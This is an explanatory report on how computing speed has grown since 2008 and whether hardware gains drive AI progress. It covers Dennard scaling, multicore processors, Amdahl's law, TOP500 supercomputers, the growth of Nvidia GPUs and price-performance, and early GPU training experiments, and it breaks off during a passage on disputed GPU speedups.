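# Growth in computing speed since 2008 and whether faster hardware will keep producing step changes in AI capability

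## What computing speed means and how it was changing in 2008

Computing speed is the number of operations a computer performs in a given time. From the first microprocessors of the early 1970s until the mid-2000s, it rose largely because each processor ran instructions faster. Since about 2008, it has risen mainly because computers do more operations at once. Much of that parallel work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that apply the same operation to many numbers at the same time, and in data centers, where many connected computers work together.

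Artificial intelligence advanced over the same years, and its large models train on this kind of hardware. Some people expect quantum computers, which store and process information in quantum states, to bring another leap. The growth in speed, its role in the advance of AI and the forecast about quantum computers each need separate evidence. Anyone can check the growth in speed, because chip makers publish speeds and shops publish prices. The claim that hardware drove the advance in AI needs evidence of what researchers could do with more operations that they could not do with fewer. The quantum forecast has the least support so far. *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, by the economists Coyle and Hampton (2023), lists the major innovations since 2005 and their applications, and its entry for quantum computing records only that the technology was at the research and development stage.

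### Four measures that need not move together

A processor works in steps, and a clock signal sets their pace. The clock rate is the number of steps per second, usually given in gigahertz (GHz), or billions per second. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a number with a fractional part, and FLOP/s is how many of these operations a machine does each second. A chip's peak FLOP/s is its clock rate multiplied by the number of these operations it can complete in each step.

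A chip with a slower clock can therefore be the faster chip. One example is Google's first Tensor Processing Unit, a chip for running neural networks. Dean (2019) reports in *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture* that it has 65,536 units, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, and a peak speed of 92 trillion operations per second. These are whole-number operations rather than FLOP, but the arithmetic is the same. Each unit does two operations per clock step, so the clock rate works out to about 0.7 GHz, less than a quarter of what desktop processors had reached a decade before. The chip was still 15 to 30 times faster on average than the GPUs and ordinary processors of its day at the work Google built it for.

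Training compute is a total, where FLOP/s is a rate. It is the number of operations that go into training one AI model:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × share of the peak achieved × seconds of training

Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 chips for 100 days, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, and achieves 40 percent of that peak. Training compute is then about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company uses 20,000 of the same chips next time, training compute doubles, but price-performance, the operations per second that one inflation-adjusted dollar of hardware buys, does not change. If the price of the chip then halves, price-performance doubles, while peak speed, achieved speed and training compute stay the same.

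Computing speed also depends on the number format. Neural networks tolerate imprecise arithmetic, so they can use shorter numbers, which need much smaller multiplier circuits. By Dean's count, a multiplier needs 64 adder circuits for Google's 16-bit format and 576 for the standard 32-bit format. Designers can therefore fit more multipliers into the same area and power, raising FLOP/s with the same transistors and clock speed. Comparing two chips' FLOP/s means little unless both figures use the same number format.

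### Why clock rates stopped rising

A transistor is a tiny electrical switch. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore described a doubling every year in 1965, and *Computing beyond Moore's Law* gives the later pace as about 18 months. People often use the name for any improvement in computers, but the law is about the number of transistors on a chip, not their speed.

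For decades, shrinking transistors made them faster without increasing the heat given off per unit of chip area. Robert Dennard of IBM and his colleagues worked out why in 1974, and engineers call the result Dennard scaling. The US National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) describes the steps. Designers shrink every dimension of the transistor, and the voltage, by the same factor, typically 1.4 per generation. Each transistor then takes up half the area, so twice as many fit, and each switches 1.4 times faster. The energy used each time a transistor switches is proportional to the capacitance (how much charge the circuit moves per volt) times the square of the voltage. Capacitance falls by a factor of 1.4 and the squared voltage by about 2, so the energy falls by about 2.7. Twice as many transistors, switching 1.4 times as often at 1/2.7 of the energy, give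 off the same heat per square millimetre as before.

Take away the falling voltage and the sum comes out differently:

| Change per generation | Voltage falls by 1.4 | Voltage stays put |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors in the same area | × 2 | × 2 |
| Switching speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 |
| Energy per switch | ÷ 2.7 | ÷ 1.4 |
| Heat from the same area | unchanged | × 2 |

In the early 2000s, voltage stopped falling at its old pace. A transistor turns on at a certain threshold voltage, but some current leaks through even when it is off. That leakage grows about tenfold each time the threshold drops by 100 millivolts. Thresholds were once near 800 millivolts, where leakage was too small to matter, but halving the threshold multiplies the leakage by about 10,000. Current leaks because, at any temperature, a few electrons have enough thermal energy to get over the barrier that should stop them. Making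 the transistor smaller does not reduce this energy. Horowitz told chip designers this was "bad news" in *Scaling, Power and the Future of CMOS*. Designers could not keep the threshold high and cut only the supply voltage, because a transistor's speed depends on the gap between the two.

The insulating layer beneath a transistor's control electrode can only be made so thin, because it leaks significantly once it is less than seven atoms thick, according to The Shape of Code's blog post *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026). The post also gives a practical minimum voltage of about 1 volt.

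Designers had little room left by then to increase power use. Through the 1990s they had raised clock rates faster than Dennard's rule allowed by splitting each instruction into more, shorter stages, which made chips draw more power. Adjusted to the same manufacturing technology, Intel's Pentium 4 was about six times faster than its 1989 i486 but drew 23 times the power. Air cooling can remove about 130 watts from a chip, and by the early 2000s the fastest processors were close to that limit.

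According to the National Research Council, single-processor performance, measured by clock rate, grew about 100-fold per decade until around 2004 and only about twofold per decade afterwards. The council expected the slower rate to continue. The Shape of Code dates the end of the rapid growth to 2007. Both dates put the slowdown before 2008, when the number of transistors per chip was still growing exponentially.

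### More cores, and the programs that gain from them

Chip makers now had more transistors each generation but no way to run them faster. Using twice as many transistors to make a single processor more elaborate raised its performance by only about half. Putting two simpler processors, called cores, on one chip offered up to double the performance and wasted less energy. The Intel figures imply that six cores as efficient as the i486 would match one Pentium 4 on about a quarter of the power, provided the work divides evenly among them. Intel, AMD and their competitors turned to multicore designs at around the same time. *A Fundamental Turn Toward Concurrency in Software*, in Dr. Dobb's, warned programmers that the "free lunch" of existing programs speeding up with each new chip would soon be over. Only software written to do several things at once would gain, a point ACM Queue also made.

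How much such software gains depends on the part of it that cannot be split. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, made the argument in 1967, and Hill and Marty (2007), in *Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*, give it as a formula. If a fraction f of a program's running time can be divided among n cores and the rest must run in order, then

speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

If a job needs 100 hours on one core, and all but one of those hours can be split among cores, it runs 14 times faster on 16 cores. On 1,024 cores, the 99 hours shrink to about six minutes but the remaining hour does not shrink, so the speedup is 91. No number of cores can raise it above 100. HPCwire's *Compilers and More* (2015) recounts that Amdahl put the sequential share of ordinary programs at about 40 percent and doubted that anyone would cut it to a third of that, so he expected parallel machines to reach a speedup of at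 most five to seven.

The pessimism was roughly right for everyday computers. Hill and Marty (2017) noted in *Retrospective on Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era* that a MacBook Pro had two cores in 2006 and only four in 2017. They blamed this partly on the same power limit, since more active transistors now meant more heat.

Sun and Chen (2010), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's law in the multicore era*, objected that the pessimistic reading of the law assumes a fixed amount of work. People who get a bigger computer often give it a bigger problem. If the part of the job that can be split among cores grows from 99 hours to 990 and the sequential part still takes one hour, 1,024 cores deliver a speedup of about 500 instead of 91. Whether the sequential part stays the same depends on the program.

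### Why neural networks suit parallel hardware

A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations, and training gradually adjusts the numerical settings, or weights, that they use. Most of the arithmetic is matrix multiplication, in which the computer combines each row of a table of inputs with each column of a table of weights. Each entry in the result is a sum of products and doesn't depend on any other entry. Multiplying two tables of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers gives almost 17 million entries, each needing 4,096 multiplications and additions, and in principle a machine could compute them all at once. Amdahl's f is therefore very close to 1 within a matrix multiplication, although the steps in the chain must still run one after another.

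In 2011 the National Research Council found no alternative to parallel systems for sustaining growth in performance, and no convincing general method of programming them. Neural networks did not need such a method. Dean observes that most models combine a handful of operations and don't benefit from much of the machinery in an ordinary processor, such as the circuits that guess which instruction comes next. A chip designer can leave that machinery out and use the space for multipliers. GPUs already had many arithmetic units for drawing images, and between 2009 and 2012 researchers began to get striking results by training neural networks on them.

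Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes that can move between a chip and its memory each second, often limits the chip's real speed. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) reports that Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a peak speed of about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers but can move only 3.35 trillion bytes per second to or from memory. To keep all its multipliers busy, the chip must perform about 300 multiply-and-add operations for every byte it moves. Large matrices easily meet this requirement because each number is used in many products. The 4,096-wide example involves about 1,365 such operations per byte, with ideal use of the chip's own fast storage. For square matrices narrower than about 900, the ratio drops below 300 and some of the multipliers sit idle.

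Real programs may run far below the peak FLOP/s on a data sheet. *Data Movement Is All You Need* (2020) found that training transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, was limited by memory and left GPUs underused. *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (2024) found that the matrix multiplications in training are generally large enough to keep the arithmetic units busy, while most other operations wait for data from memory. It also found that much of the work of generating text with a finished model is limited by memory, because the model produces its output one piece at a time. Faster multipliers alone would do little to speed up that work.

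### Doubling times and step changes

Growth rates are easier to compare as doubling times. If a quantity multiplies by g every year, it has doubled after T years when g^T = 2, which gives

T = ln 2 / ln g

The 100-fold growth per decade before 2004 is a factor of about 1.58 a year. Dividing the natural logarithm of 2 by that of the yearly factor (0.693 / 0.460) gives a doubling time of about 1.5 years. The twofold growth per decade that followed has a doubling time of ten years.

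A "step change" here means a gain that arrives at once, or nearly so, and is worth several years of progress at the earlier rate. By the same arithmetic, if a measure doubles every two years, a sudden 32-fold gain is five doublings, or ten years of progress. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* sizes jumps this way, and gives the example of a 2007 jump in the strength of chess programs that equalled a bit over five years of earlier progress. The result depends on which earlier trend is extended, which is a matter of judgement. If the measure doubles every six months instead, the same 32-fold gain is worth only two and a half years.

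A step change in hardware speed also does not automatically produce a step change in AI capability. A 32-fold rise in FLOP/s describes only the hardware, so what AI systems can do with it needs a separate measure and trend line.

### Four views of what comes next

People who accept most of this history still disagree about where it leads:

- Parallel hardware made modern AI possible, and more of it will keep driving AI forward.
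- The improvements still to be had from chips are nearly used up, as those from clock rates were in the mid-2000s.
- The growth in computing for AI comes mainly from buying more chips, so it will last only as long as buyers can keep paying for them and powering them.
- Quantum computers will bring the next step, because for some problems they need far fewer operations than any conventional machine.

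## How much faster computers have become since 2008

How much faster computers have become since 2008 depends on the machine and the task. A single processor running one program at a time has improved slowly. The speed at which the best GPUs multiply tables of 16-bit numbers has grown almost as fast as the speed of desktop processors did in the late 1990s. Most other measures fall in between.

### Single processors

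Clock rates have barely changed since the mid-2000s, but a processor can also get faster by doing more in each clock cycle or by having more cores. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), an industry body, measures computer performance using sets of real programs. Its "speed" score reflects how long a computer takes to finish one task. Its "rate" score reflects how many tasks a computer finishes in a given time when it runs many at once, so extra cores raise it.

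Coyle and Hampton combined three editions of these tests into one record that runs to 2022. Speed scores began to improve more slowly around 2005, when clock rates stalled. Rate scores kept improving at their old pace until around 2015, then slowed too. The extra cores therefore made up for the stalled clocks for about a decade, as long as the user had many tasks to run.

Their yearly growth rates are for the cost of computing, not for speed alone, and the percentages need converting because they are base-10 logarithms. A listed decline of 10.9 percent a year means that the cost fell by a factor of 10^0.109, or 1.29, every year, so a dollar bought 29 percent more computing each year. For many whole-number programs running at once, computing per dollar grew 80 percent a year from 2000 to 2005, 29 percent from 2005 to 2015, and 12 percent from 2015 to 2022. For one task at a time, it grew 29,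 15 and 6 percent a year over the same periods, though the 6 percent is too uncertain to distinguish from no growth.

In one of the four sets of tests, which covers single tasks that use numbers with fractional parts, the trend reversed after 2015 and the cost of computing rose by about 15 percent a year. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and other heavy users may have pushed up prices, and that chip shortages during the pandemic may have added to the increase. Their scores come mainly from high-end servers, so the trend may be different for laptops and phones.

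### Supercomputers

The TOP500 list has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year since 1993. It covers only machines whose owners submit a result. The ranking is based on speed in a test called Linpack, in which each machine solves a very large set of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. Speeds are usually given in petaflop/s (10^15 FLOP/s) or exaflop/s (10^18 FLOP/s).

In June 2008, IBM's Roadrunner topped the TOP500 list of supercomputers with a speed of about one petaflop/s. In June 2026, a Chinese machine, LineShine, topped it with 2.198 exaflop/s, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). That is a rise of about 2,200-fold in 18 years, or 53 percent a year. Nearly all of the increase comes from parallelism. LineShine has 13.8 million processor cores, which run at 1.55 GHz, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world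 crown* (2026). That is well below the clock rate of a good desktop computer from 2004. LineShine has no GPUs, which is unusual for a machine near the top of the list. Of the 500 machines on the November 2026 list, 291 use GPUs or similar chips to speed up the arithmetic.

Most of the growth came by June 2022, when the American machine Frontier reached about 1.1 exaflop/s. The top speed had grown by about 65 percent a year since Roadrunner. In the four years since Frontier, the top speed has only doubled, growing by 19 percent a year. Part of that gain comes from building bigger machines. LineShine is 22 percent faster than El Capitan, the American machine it displaced, but draws 42 percent more power.

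The November 2026 list changed little from June. The top ten machines are the same, and only 27 of the 500 are new, the fewest ever. The combined speed of all 500 rose 4.4 percent in six months, to 19.57 exaflop/s. Still, a machine now needs 2.857 petaflop/s to make the list, nearly three times the speed that put Roadrunner at the top.

The list's organisers blame AI companies for buying up the memory and other parts that new supercomputers need, rather than a slowdown in technology, according to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026). The size of the AI sites makes this plausible. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI and its hardware, estimates in *Trends in AI* that the largest site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Each H100 can perform roughly 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic,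 so the site's peak is about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s. LineShine runs about 3.6 times faster when it mixes in shorter number formats, reaching about 8 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Even at a third of its peak, Colossus 2 would be some 60 times faster at that kind of work.

The TOP500 therefore leaves out the largest computers now running, and its slowdown is weak evidence about chips. The shortage of parts may not fully explain the slowdown, though, because the top speed was already growing slowly before this year's lists.

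### Peak speed and achieved speed

A supercomputer's Linpack score is the speed it reached on a real calculation. LineShine's 2.198 exaflop/s is about 80 percent of its theoretical peak of 2.736. Few programs come as close to peak speed as Linpack, which works on large, dense tables of numbers and uses each number many times, as the matrix multiplications in a neural network do.

A second test, the High-Performance Conjugate Gradient benchmark (HPCG), is closer to many scientific simulations. Most entries in its tables are zero, so the machine does little arithmetic on each number it fetches and spends most of its time waiting for memory. On TOP500's *HPCG* (2025) list, El Capitan reaches 17.41 petaflop/s, less than 1 percent of its 1,809 petaflop/s on Linpack. Japan's Fugaku, which ranked seventh on Linpack at the time, reaches 16 petaflop/s, so the two machines are about equally fast for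 programs like these.

The GPU figures in the rest of this section are peak speeds from data sheets. Peak speeds are easy to compare across years, but Nvidia calculates them at a "boost" clock rate that a chip can hold only for a short time before it gets too hot.

### Nvidia's data center GPUs

The most detailed record of GPU progress comes from a group at MIT. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, collected the specifications of 102 GPUs that Nvidia sold for data centers between 2007 and 2025. Nvidia has more than 90 percent of that market. For each specification, they fitted a curve of steady exponential growth:

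speed = α × e^(βt)

Here t is the year, α sets the starting level and β sets the rate of growth. Taking logarithms gives a straight line, ln(speed) = ln α + βt, which ordinary regression fits to the chip data. The yearly growth rate is e^β − 1. For 16-bit speed in the best chips, the estimate of β is about 0.52, so speed grew 68.7 percent a year and doubled every 1.32 years.

They did this for all 102 chips and again for the best chip of each year. The best chip was the one with the highest average peak speed across the 16-bit (FP16), 32-bit (FP32) and 64-bit (FP64) number formats, among chips whose launch price they could find.

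| Growth per year | Best chip of each year | All 102 chips |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 speed | 68.7% | 62.3% |
| FP32 speed | 57.8% | 51.4% |
| FP64 speed | 41.2% | 20.1% to 40.1% |
| Memory size | 29.8% | 23.4% |
| Memory bandwidth | 29.6% | 22.6% |
| Launch price | 22.7% | 14.8% |
| Power | 8.6% | 4.6% |

Differences in yearly growth compound into very large ones over 18 years. At 68.7 percent a year, FP16 speed grows by a factor of 1.687^18, or about 12,000, while memory bandwidth, at 29.6 percent a year, grows by a factor of 1.296^18, or about 100. A program that does large matrix multiplications could in principle run 12,000 times faster than in 2007, but one that mostly waits for memory would run only about 100 times faster. To keep all its multipliers busy, a chip must now do over 100 times as many operations on each byte it fetches as in 2007, which may limit how much faster multipliers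 can help in future.

The 12,000 figure is the growth of a trend line, not a comparison of two actual chips. A trend line runs through the middle of the data and can miss the values at both ends. For example, the power trend implies 4.4-fold growth over 18 years, but the actual chips went from 171 watts to 1,100, a 6.4-fold increase.

Speed grew much faster than power use, so these chips also became more efficient. FP16 speed per watt in the best chip of each year grew by 55.4 percent a year. But the price per chip also rose, on a trend equivalent to a 40-fold increase over 18 years, before adjusting for inflation.

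#### The jump in 2017

Growth was less smooth than the fitted curve. In 2017, Nvidia's V100 introduced Tensor Cores, units dedicated to multiplying small matrices. An ordinary GPU core does one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, while a first-generation Tensor Core did 64 of each, enough to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices and add a third.

The speeds that Epoch AI lists for individual chips show the effect. Nvidia's P100, from April 2016, had a 16-bit peak of 2.1 × 10^13 FLOP/s. The V100 followed in June 2017 with 1.2 × 10^14, almost six times as much. Between 2008 and 2016, peak speeds in the same list had doubled roughly every one and a half to two years, depending on whether the P100's 16-bit or 32-bit speed is used. At that rate, the increase from the P100 to the V100 would have taken four or five years rather than about 15 months.

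That gain is the closest to a step change in this record, but it applied only to 16-bit matrix multiplication. The V100's ordinary cores were just 1.5 times as fast as the P100's. Neural networks were among the few programs that could use the whole gain. Nvidia added a 32-bit version in 2020.

#### Chips that got slower

Among Nvidia's best chips, the speed of 64-bit arithmetic (FP64) peaked with the H100 in 2022 and has fallen since. AI doesn't need such long numbers, and Nvidia has apparently been giving the space on the chip to shorter formats. The table gives a range because chips differ in how many 64-bit units they have. Chips with few of them improved by only 20.1 percent a year, and chips with more improved by 40.1 percent. The newest AI chip may be slower than an older one for climate models that need 64-bit numbers.

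AMD, Nvidia's main rival, has made different choices, and in 2025 its best chip was about 63 times faster than Nvidia's in 64-bit arithmetic. In 16-bit arithmetic, Nvidia's best chip was 5.1 times faster than AMD's in 2017, when only Nvidia had matrix units, but by 2025 AMD's was 1.12 times faster. Nvidia's record is therefore a fair guide to the best chips anyone could buy, at least in the 16-bit format, which matters most for AI.

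### Why other estimates of GPU progress differ

Epoch AI estimates that 16-bit speed in machine-learning hardware has grown by 36 percent a year, doubling every 2.3 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues found growth of 62 percent a year across all the chips they studied. Over ten years, speed would increase 22-fold at Epoch AI's rate and 125-fold at Del Sozzo and colleagues' rate.

Part of the gap comes from the choice of chips. Epoch AI includes gaming cards and chips from Google, Amazon, Huawei and many smaller makers, and it gives a chip that hardly anyone bought the same weight as one that fills data centers. A third estimate covers an even wider range. Baily and his co-authors, economists who studied laptop, desktop and data center GPUs together, found growth of only 23 percent a year, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues.

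The treatment of Tensor Cores matters at least as much. Epoch AI tracks matrix units as a separate series, and its 36 percent describes ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues switch to the Tensor Core speed as soon as a chip has one. Two chips on Epoch AI's list show how much depends on this:

| 16-bit peak speed | P100 (2016) | H100 (2022) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cores only | 2.1 × 10^13 | 1.3 × 10^14 | about 33% |
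| Tensor Cores where present | 2.1 × 10^13 | 9.9 × 10^14 | about 82% |

Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that the two belong together because a designer who adds more of one has to give up some of the silicon area used for the other. This seems right for AI, since a company that trains neural networks will use the matrix units. Epoch AI's figure is the better guide for programs that can't use them.

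The MIT figures are a little high because Del Sozzo and colleagues use 32-bit speeds for Nvidia's chips before 2016, when those chips had no 16-bit hardware. The later switch to shorter numbers therefore counts as extra speed. The researchers reply that the older chips ran 16-bit work on their 32-bit units, so users at the time had no faster option.

#### Huang's law

"Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, is the claim that GPUs improve much faster than Moore's law predicts. An early version claimed a 25-fold improvement every five years, or 90 percent a year. Epoch AI tested that rate against 470 GPUs from 2006 to 2021 and found it far too high. At a trade show in 2024, Nvidia presented a stronger version, a 1,000-fold gain in eight years, or 138 percent a year.

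The 1,000-fold figure comes from comparing the P100 in 2016, at 19 trillion operations per second, with the B200 in 2024, at 20,000 trillion. But the P100's speed is for 16-bit numbers and the B200's is for 4-bit numbers. Halving the length of the numbers usually doubles the speed, so going from 16 bits to 4 accounts for a factor of about four. The B200 also needs "sparsity" to reach its figure. This feature doubles the speed if at least two in every four numbers are zero, which they often aren't.

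With both removed, the B200 does about 2,500 trillion operations per second, close to the 2,200 trillion that Epoch AI lists for its 16-bit speed. The gain falls to about 130-fold, or 84 percent a year. This is still more than the 68.7 percent a year for the best chips since 2007, largely because the comparison starts the year before Tensor Cores arrived and so includes all of that jump.

So Nvidia's 1,000-fold gain combines a roughly 130-fold gain in speed at the same kind of arithmetic with an eightfold gain from using shorter numbers, which make the arithmetic easier. AI developers can sometimes use the shorter numbers and so benefit from both gains. But numbers can't keep getting shorter for long, because there is little left to cut from a 4-bit number.

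### Computing power per dollar

A faster chip does not help a buyer much if its price rises just as fast. The 470-GPU study found that 32-bit speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years between 2006 and 2021, a rise of about 32 percent a year. It doubled every 2.07 years for the 26 GPUs in the set that researchers had used for well-known AI models. Epoch AI attributed part of the difference to researchers choosing better GPUs over time.

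Coyle and Hampton analysed the same GPU data and found a slowdown. Converted the same way as before, their figures show that speed per dollar grew by about 39 percent a year until 2015 and 21 percent a year from then until 2022. Ordinary processors averaged only 3 percent in the later period. But the GPU figures are for 32-bit speeds on ordinary cores, so they leave out the improvement that mattered most to AI after 2017. Del Sozzo and colleagues, who include it, find that 16-bit speed per dollar grew by 40.8 percent a year from 2007 to 2025. They could not find launch prices for about a third of their chips, and big customers often negotiate their own prices.

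Epoch AI has since looked at what buyers actually bought. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, it added up the computing power of all the AI chips sold and divided by what buyers paid for them, in 2025 dollars:

performance per dollar = total (speed × bits per number × chips sold) / total (price × chips sold)

Multiplying by the number of bits stops a chip from scoring higher just because it uses shorter numbers. If a chip does twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones, it gets the same score for both. The totals depend on sales, so popular chips count for more.

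On this measure, performance per dollar grew by 49 percent a year, doubling every 1.7 years. Until the middle of 2024 it grew by only about 6 percent a year, because most spending went on the same chip, the H100, whose price fell only slightly. Then Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, went on sale, and performance per dollar roughly doubled within a year. Compared with the H100, the Blackwell GB200 provided about 1.8 times as much computing power per dollar, and the later GB300 provided 2.3 times as much. By the last quarter of 2025, Blackwell chips made up nearly four-fifths of spending.

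Blackwell brought a doubling, which was a jump but not a step change. A doubling takes 1.7 years on average, and this one followed more than a year of almost no progress, so buyers were catching up with the trend.

Twelve quarters with one change of hardware generation provide little data for estimating a trend, and Epoch AI's range of uncertainty is wide, from 36 to 66 percent a year. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40 percent. However, a longer comparison gives some support to the estimate of 49 percent. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and has about 200 times the performance, so it offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar. Over nine years, that is an increase of 49 percent a year.

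Prices also include the seller's profit, so if competition forced Nvidia to cut its prices, performance per dollar would rise even if the chips didn't improve. Google's TPU v6e offers 5.9 times as much computing power per dollar as the H100, well ahead of any Nvidia chip. But Google designs the TPU itself, and Epoch AI counts only what Google pays its manufacturing partners. For Nvidia's chips, it counts the price to an outside customer, which includes Nvidia's high margin.

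### Growth rates side by side

| Measure | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors, one task at a time, per dollar (achieved) | 2005–2015 | 15% | 4.8 years |
| | 2015–2022 | 6%, uncertain | 12.5 years |
| Processors, many tasks at once, per dollar (achieved) | 2005–2015 | 29% | 2.8 years |
| | 2015–2022 | 12% | 5.9 years |
| Fastest supercomputer on the TOP500, 64-bit (achieved) | 2008–2022 | 65% | 1.4 years |
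| | 2022–2026 | 19% | 4 years |
| Best Nvidia data center GPU, 16-bit (peak) | 2007–2025 | 68.7% | 1.3 years |
| Best Nvidia data center GPU, 32-bit (peak) | 2007–2025 | 57.8% | 1.5 years |
| Best Nvidia data center GPU, 64-bit (peak) | 2011–2024 | 41.2% | 2 years |
| Best Nvidia data center GPU, memory bandwidth (peak) | 2007–2025 | 29.6% | 2.7 years |
| AI chips from many makers, 16-bit, without matrix units (peak) | 2016–2025 | 36% | 2.3 years |
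| Huang's law, 16-bit to 4-bit with sparsity (peak) | 2016–2024 | 138% | 0.8 years |
| GPUs, 32-bit speed per dollar (peak) | 2006–2021 | 32% | 2.5 years |
| AI chips sold, performance per dollar (peak) | 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 years |

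## The case that parallel hardware created modern AI and will keep driving it

Faster GPUs help AI only if researchers can turn the extra operations into better systems. Sutton (2019), a computer scientist, argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that researchers have always managed this in the long run. He writes that over 70 years of AI research, "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective".

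Sutton's argument starts from the falling cost of computation. Most researchers plan as if they will never have more computing power than they have now, so the main way to improve a program is to build in human knowledge of the problem. This works for a time. But over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computing power becomes available, and a simpler program that can use it performs better. Sutton names two methods that can use almost any amount of computation: search, such as trying out long sequences of chess moves, and learning.

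The chess program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and neural networks later did better still using even less of that knowledge.

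Sutton chose these cases to make his point, and he does not discuss fields where more computation failed to help. In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, the economist DeLong (2025) agrees that general methods combined with computation keep outperforming other approaches, but asks for what range of problems this holds.

Suleyman (2026) makes the claim for today's hardware in *The Exponential Compute Ramp*. Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division, calls growth in usable operations the "core driver" of AI progress and says everything else in the field follows from it. By his figures, training compute for the largest models rose from 10^14 FLOP around 2010 to over 10^26 in 2025, and he expects AI to keep improving for as long as that growth lasts. Microsoft sells computing power and designs its own AI chip, which Suleyman praises in the essay, so his employer gains if readers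 agree with him.

### How a GPU trains a neural network

To see how training adjusts a network's weights, take one layer with 4,096 inputs and 11,008 outputs. It has a weight for every pair of input and output, about 45 million in all. The GPU keeps these weights in its own memory as a table, W, and repeats the following steps:

1. It takes in a batch of examples, such as 192 images. Their inputs form a table, X, with one row per example.
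2. It multiplies the tables. The result, Y = XW, holds the layer's outputs for the whole batch, about 2.1 million numbers.
3. The later layers do the same with their own weights, and the program compares the final outputs with the right answers.
4. Working backward from the last layer, the program calculates how a small change in each output of each layer would change the error. For this layer, the results form a table, E. Researchers call this method backpropagation.
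5. It calculates XᵀE, which gives the effect of each weight on the error, and EWᵀ, which carries the error back to the layer before. (The ᵀ means that rows and columns change places.)
6. It moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error: W ← W − ηXᵀE, where η sets the size of the step.

Nearly all the arithmetic is in the three matrix products. Each takes one multiplication and one addition per weight per example, so for a network that uses each weight once per example

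training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of examples processed

A modern GPU divides each matrix product among thousands of arithmetic units. Suleyman compares the chip to a room full of people with calculators, who often sit idle until someone hands them more numbers. Batches keep the units busier, because the chip can use each weight it fetches from memory for 192 examples instead of one. But the batches have to run in order, since each one starts from the weights the previous one produced.

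### Early experiments on graphics cards

Until 2007, anyone who wanted to train a neural network on a GPU had to rewrite the calculation as a series of graphics operations (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010, *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*). In 2007, Nvidia released CUDA, a general programming language for its GPUs.

Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, used CUDA to train a type of network that learns from unlabeled images. The earlier networks of this type that they list had between 1.6 and 3.8 million weights, and they wanted 100 million. They compared a GeForce GTX 280, a gaming card with 240 arithmetic units, with a dual-core processor running at 3.16 GHz. These are the times to process a million examples:

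| Weights in the network | Dual-core processor | GPU | GPU speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 million | 497 seconds | 39 seconds | 12.9 |
| 4.2 million | 2,987 seconds | 184 seconds | 16.2 |
| 37 million | 93,586 seconds | 1,376 seconds | 68.0 |
| 45 million | 125,381 seconds | 1,726 seconds | 72.6 |

At the largest size, the GPU took 29 minutes and the processor almost 35 hours. At these speeds, ten million examples would take about five hours on the GPU and two weeks on the processor.

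Moving data was the main difficulty. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices on the GPU took about 20 milliseconds, but the arithmetic accounted for only 0.5 percent of that time. The rest was spent copying numbers between the computer's main memory and the GPU. Raina and colleagues therefore kept the weights on the GPU throughout and sent over the examples in large blocks. They reported only running times, which show that large networks had become practical but not whether large networks were any better.

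Cireşan and colleagues took up that question with the same model of card. They used MNIST, a 1998 collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Researchers had moved from simple networks to more complicated methods on MNIST, and Cireşan and colleagues wanted to know whether deep versions of the simple networks didn't work or just needed more training. They used ordinary backpropagation, which they call "ancient", and distorted the images slightly before each pass so that the network rarely saw the same one twice. Their best network had 12 million weights and trained for 114.5 hours. It misread 0.35 percent of the test digits, against 0.39 percent for the best earlier method.

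They concluded that progress in hardware may matter more than progress in algorithms. Their result is weak support for that, because the difference of 35 mistakes against 39 on 10,000 test digits could easily be chance. It does show that an old method could match newer, more complicated ones once it had enough computing power. Their comparison of networks of different sizes is stronger evidence. The error fell steadily from 0.49 percent with 1.3 million weights to 0.35 percent with 12.1 million. But a network with 8.9 million weights in nine hidden layers did worse than one with 6.7 million in four, so size was not the only factor.

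The group then used GPUs to train convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) reported the best published results on two collections of small object images, with error rates of 2.53 percent on NORB and 19.51 percent on CIFAR10.

### The dispute over GPU speedups

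Lee and colleagues at Intel, which makes ordinary processors, argued in 2010 that comparisons like these overstated the GPU's advantage. They found that GPUs were only about 2.5 times faster on average than ordinary processors running well-tuned programs.

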